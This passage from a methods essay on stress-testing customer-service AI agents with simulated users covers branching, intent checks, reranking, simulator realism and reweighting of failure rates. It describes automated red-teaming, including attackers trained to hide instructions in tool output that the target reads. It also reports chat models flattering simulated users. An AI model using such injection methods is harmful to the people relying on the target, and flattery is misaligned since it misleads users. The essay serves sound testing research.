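After the tests, Nakash and colleagues checked whether the customer messages in the airline tasks had stayed on task. A language model read the purpose of a task and one customer message, and judged whether the message pursued the same core goal. It judged that 28.12% of the original messages missed the intent, compared with 25.27% of the messages that replaced them. They conclude that branching does not weaken alignment with the task and slightly improves it.

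The improvement may be due to chance. There were 186 misses instead of 207, out of about 736 messages of each kind, judging from the percentages (the paper gives 700). If the messages were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference.

The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which also played the customer in the main tests, so it may have accepted its own misreadings of a task. Nakash and colleagues inspected a sample of its verdicts by hand and found them consistent, but they don't report the sample size or the rate of agreement. They left out retail and telecom because only the airline tasks come with a stated purpose.

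A quarter of the messages failed whether or not DIVERT had replaced them, which is harder to explain. The judge saw each message without the surrounding conversation, so it may have failed appropriate replies, such as "Yes, that's the right booking", that don't mention the customer's goal. Messages written to challenge the target may mention the goal more often, which would give them an advantage in this check.

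Simulators also lose track of their goals. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) examined 52 conversations, drawn partly from τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, and found cases where simulators built on two small models did not follow their assigned goal. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed retail conversations with simulated users and blamed the simulated user alone for 40% of the failures. Not all of these were cases of drift, but a tester would wrongly count them against the target.

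The check also can't show whether selection favours off-task messages, because the judge didn't see the rejected candidates. If selection made no difference, about 25% of all candidates would have missed the intent. If it always picked an off-task candidate when there was one, a miss rate of only 9% among all candidates would have produced the same result.

DIVERT did not reject any message for being off task, and Nakash and colleagues don't report how many of the off-task branches failed. About 55% of the airline branches with GPT-OSS-120B as the target ended in failure. If a quarter of the airline branches really were off task, they could account for anything from none of the failures to almost half. Recounting without the off-task branches would show how much they affect the failure rate.

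### Reject first, then rank

The simplest remedy is to run the intent check before the selection. A judge checks each candidate, and the program discards those that are off task, then picks the least similar of the rest. In the kettle example, the program discards the address message and picks the one about the promised refund.

This adds three short judgements per branch. If the judge rejected each candidate independently with a probability of one quarter, it would reject all three about 1.6% of the time, and the program could then ask for new ones. The judge would need to see the conversation, or it would reject many ordinary answers. It should also check whether the candidate changes a fact that affects the correct outcome.

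Rejection discards off-task messages no matter how novel they are. However, a cautious judge may also discard the odd but legitimate messages that the tester wanted.

### Pulling messages towards an example

Beutel and colleagues built a pull towards the task into their attacker's training. The attacker's prompt contains an example attack for each goal, and a "few-shot similarity" reward encourages it to stay close to that example. If $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two, the reward is

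$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s - 0.75)}}.$$

A similarity of 0.85 gives a reward of 0.73, and a similarity of 0.65 gives only 0.27. Beutel and colleagues multiply this reward by the others so that the attacker can't make up for a very low score on one by doing well on another. However, they apply the similarity reward only to the first attack in a sequence and the reward for being different only to later ones, so no message is subject to both.

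Their results show that an attacker can drift far from its specific goal. In the test with unsafe replies, the reward for success averaged two scores, one for whether a moderation model found the reply unsafe and one for whether the reply met the specific goal. The attackers mostly earned the first score. Those trained to make a series of different attempts got an unsafe reply 79% to 86% of the time but met the specific goal only 3% of the time. An attacker trained on single attempts, which training always pulled toward the example, met the goal 15% of the time.

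In another test, the attacker had to hide instructions in material that the target read, such as a function's output. Only achieving the specific goal counted as success, and the attackers trained on a series of attempts did so 35% to 42% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that testers should score the exact task, because an attacker will drift towards any easier goal that is also rewarded.

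### Weighing relevance against novelty

Search engines have a similar problem, since the ten pages that best match a query may all say the same thing. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed maximal marginal relevance, which ranks a document higher for matching the query and lower for resembling documents already chosen. Adapted to candidate messages, the formula in the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Novelty & Diversity* (2014), a set of lecture slides, becomes

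$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \Big[ \lambda \cos(c, q) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{e \in E} \cos(c, e) \Big].$$

Here $q$ is a description of the task, $E$ is the reference set, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of relevance. When $\lambda = 0$, this is the rule from adaptive random testing.

The following table applies the formula to the three kettle candidates. The reference set contains only the original message, and the similarities to the task are also invented.

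| Candidate | Similarity to the task | Similarity to the original | Score, λ = 0.3 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in its box | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.335 | −0.025 | 0.595 |
| Promised refund | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.224 | 0.040 | 0.568 |
| Change of address | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.135 | −0.025 | 0.195 |

At $\lambda$ = 0.5, for example, the promised refund scores 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.04. The program chooses it for any $\lambda$ between about 0.42 and 0.78. Below that range the program chooses the change of address, and above it the conventional message about the box.

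The right value of $\lambda$ will vary with the task and the embedding model, and a tester would have to find it by trial and error. If the program measured relevance against the original message instead of using the task description as $q$, the score would reduce to $(2\lambda - 1)\cos(c, e)$, and the program would always pick either the most or the least similar candidate.

Measuring relevance with an embedding also has the faults described earlier. "Yes, that's the right booking" would score as barely relevant, while "I no longer want a refund for the kettle" would probably score as highly relevant. For a handful of candidates, it seems safer to have a judge reject the off-task ones and then rank the rest than to use a weighted sum.

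### Staying on task after the junction

Each of these methods examines a single message, but the customer can also drift later in the branch. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving its simulated users fixed objectives at set turns, such as mentioning a deadline in the third message. The simulator still generates the wording and responds to the target.

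When a model checked which planned objectives each conversation covered, repeated runs of the same scenario differed 6.1% of the time with the fixed objectives and 18.9% of the time without them. In the kettle test, the tester could require the customer to bring up the refund again by the fifth turn. This would reduce variety somewhat, since every branch would then include that request.

### Do selected messages resemble real users?

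A message can stay on task and still be one that no customer would send. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared real users directly with simulated ones. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chat models, and then GPT-4o played each person in the same experiment, using that person's background and description of their own values.

A language model rated messages from human and simulated users from 1 to 10 for naturalness, which covered informality, imperfect grammar and short fragments. The human messages averaged 7.28 and the simulated ones 2.27. Simulated users also flattered the chat model more (3.41 against 1.18) and repeated details from their profiles more (3.62 against 1.36).

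The simulated users' messages were also less varied. In every type of conversation, messages from different simulated users were much closer together in embedding space than messages from different people. People brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while simulated users tended to raise general policy debates such as universal basic income.

Selecting dissimilar messages doesn't necessarily close this gap, because the program measures distance from the simulator's own message, not closeness to a real customer's. A real customer might answer "nope works fine". If all three candidates are long and polished, none of them will look like that, and the one least similar to the simulator's message may be the most elaborate. Selection could also help, because a candidate in which the customer refuses to cooperate may be more lifelike than an original in which the customer agrees to everything.

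The chat models also became more flattering and more opinionated with simulated users. When a person became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply, but when a simulated user did so, the model flattered less. A long branch could therefore elicit behaviour from the target that real customers wouldn't, or miss behaviour that they would.

These findings come from open-ended chats without a selection step, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that giving GPT-4o a profile is a fairly simple way to simulate a person. The simulated users who held their own conversations still ranked the four chat models in the same overall order as the people did, but they picked the corresponding person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

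Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report more favourable ratings. Their experts gave simulated users an average of 3.07 out of 4 for realism and rated 81% of conversations somewhat or very realistic. But the experts judged whether each conversation was plausible, without comparing it with human ones. Every conversation in a set can be plausible even if the set as a whole is very different from the mix that real users produce.

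For customer service, a tester could run a better test using the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected on τ-bench. The tester could find turns where the target asked a person and a simulator the same question, then measure whether the selected candidate is closer to the human answers than a random candidate is.

### Why the failure rate is not a deployment rate

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. The same is true of a whole set of such inputs. Suppose that 95% of the shop's customers behave in ordinary ways and get a wrongful refund 2% of the time, while the other 5% behave unusually and get one 30% of the time. The true failure rate is

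$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.034,$$

or 3.4%. A test split evenly between the two groups would report 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 16%, almost five times as much. The target behaves identically in both calculations.

In ImpactBench, the models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the relevant tests, so they showed it in about 47%. But the simulated users had secret instructions to provoke a failure, and experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they reviewed. The 47% therefore measures how often the models fail when users try to make them fail, and is weak evidence of how often harm occurs in everyday use.

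Counting failing tasks or using ASR@k doesn't avoid the problem, since both also rise with the number of attempts.

### Reweighting the results

If the tester knows how common each kind of customer is, she can correct the rate by multiplying each failure by a weight, which is the group's share of real customers divided by its share of the test. With 200 conversations split evenly, the calculation looks like this:

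| Customers | Share of real customers | Share of the test | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 50% | 2 of 100 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Unusual | 5% | 50% | 30 of 100 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The weighted failures add up to 6.8, and 6.8 / 200 = 3.4%, the true rate.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula, known as importance sampling. In simplified notation, it is

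$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if conversation $x_i$ failed and 0 otherwise, $p$ is its probability in the setting the tester cares about, and $q$ is its probability in the test. The paper uses the formula to estimate rare failures of one model from the outputs of another that fails more often. Both probabilities can be calculated there because both come from models. Nobody can calculate the probability that a real customer will send a particular message.

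The test must also cover every kind of failure that occurs in real use. If it contained only unusual customers, no weighting of the results could recover the 2% failure rate among ordinary ones. DIVERT's full rollouts help because they at least show how the target handles the simulator's ordinary behaviour.

Even with the right weights, a few failures can account for most of the estimate. In the table, two ordinary failures make up more than half of the weighted total. One more ordinary failure would raise the estimate from 3.4% to about 4.4%, while one more unusual failure would raise it by only 0.05 percentage points. The estimate's standard error is about 1.3 points, roughly what the tester would get from 200 randomly chosen customers. Testing extra unusual customers therefore hasn't made the overall estimate more precise, but it has provided about 100 conversations with them instead of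 10.

Part of DIVERT's distortion can be undone. If the model writes a candidate $u$ with probability $q(u)$, and a random candidate is more similar to the original than $u$ is with probability $m(u)$, then the program selects $u$ with probability

$$K \, q(u) \, m(u)^{K-1},$$

ignoring ties. With three candidates, the least similar message that the model can write becomes three times as common. A message of median similarity becomes three-quarters as common, and the most similar message almost disappears. For the same junctions, the failure rate of selected messages can therefore be at most three times that of random candidates. The tester could correct for this with weights, or simply continue a random candidate from some junctions.

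That correction makes the results represent the model's candidates, not real customers. To represent real customers, the tester could group real support conversations by what customers do, such as citing a promise or disputing a date, and weight each group of test messages by its share of those conversations. This works only if the test messages in each group fail about as often as the real ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives reason to doubt that, because it found that rewriting harmful requests without changing their meaning shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

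### What to report

Failure rates from selected messages can also mislead when used to compare targets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable. DIVERT branches from each target's own conversations, so two targets face different messages at different junctions. One may have a higher failure rate because its conversations offered better opportunities to cause a failure, even if both targets handle any given message equally well.

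A tester can prevent most misreadings by reporting:

- failures and totals for full rollouts and selected branches separately, with a random-candidate comparison if there is one;
- the number of candidates, the similarity measure and the reference set;
- how many selected messages left the task or changed the correct outcome, and whether the counts include them;
- the source of the weights, if the report gives a rate for real users.

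Any claim about real users also needs a check with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the main conclusions hold. Without such a check or a source for the weights, the kettle tester can report that the target wrongly issued a refund in 30 of 100 branches with selected messages and 2 of 100 ordinary rollouts. The tester can't report that the target fails 16% of customers.
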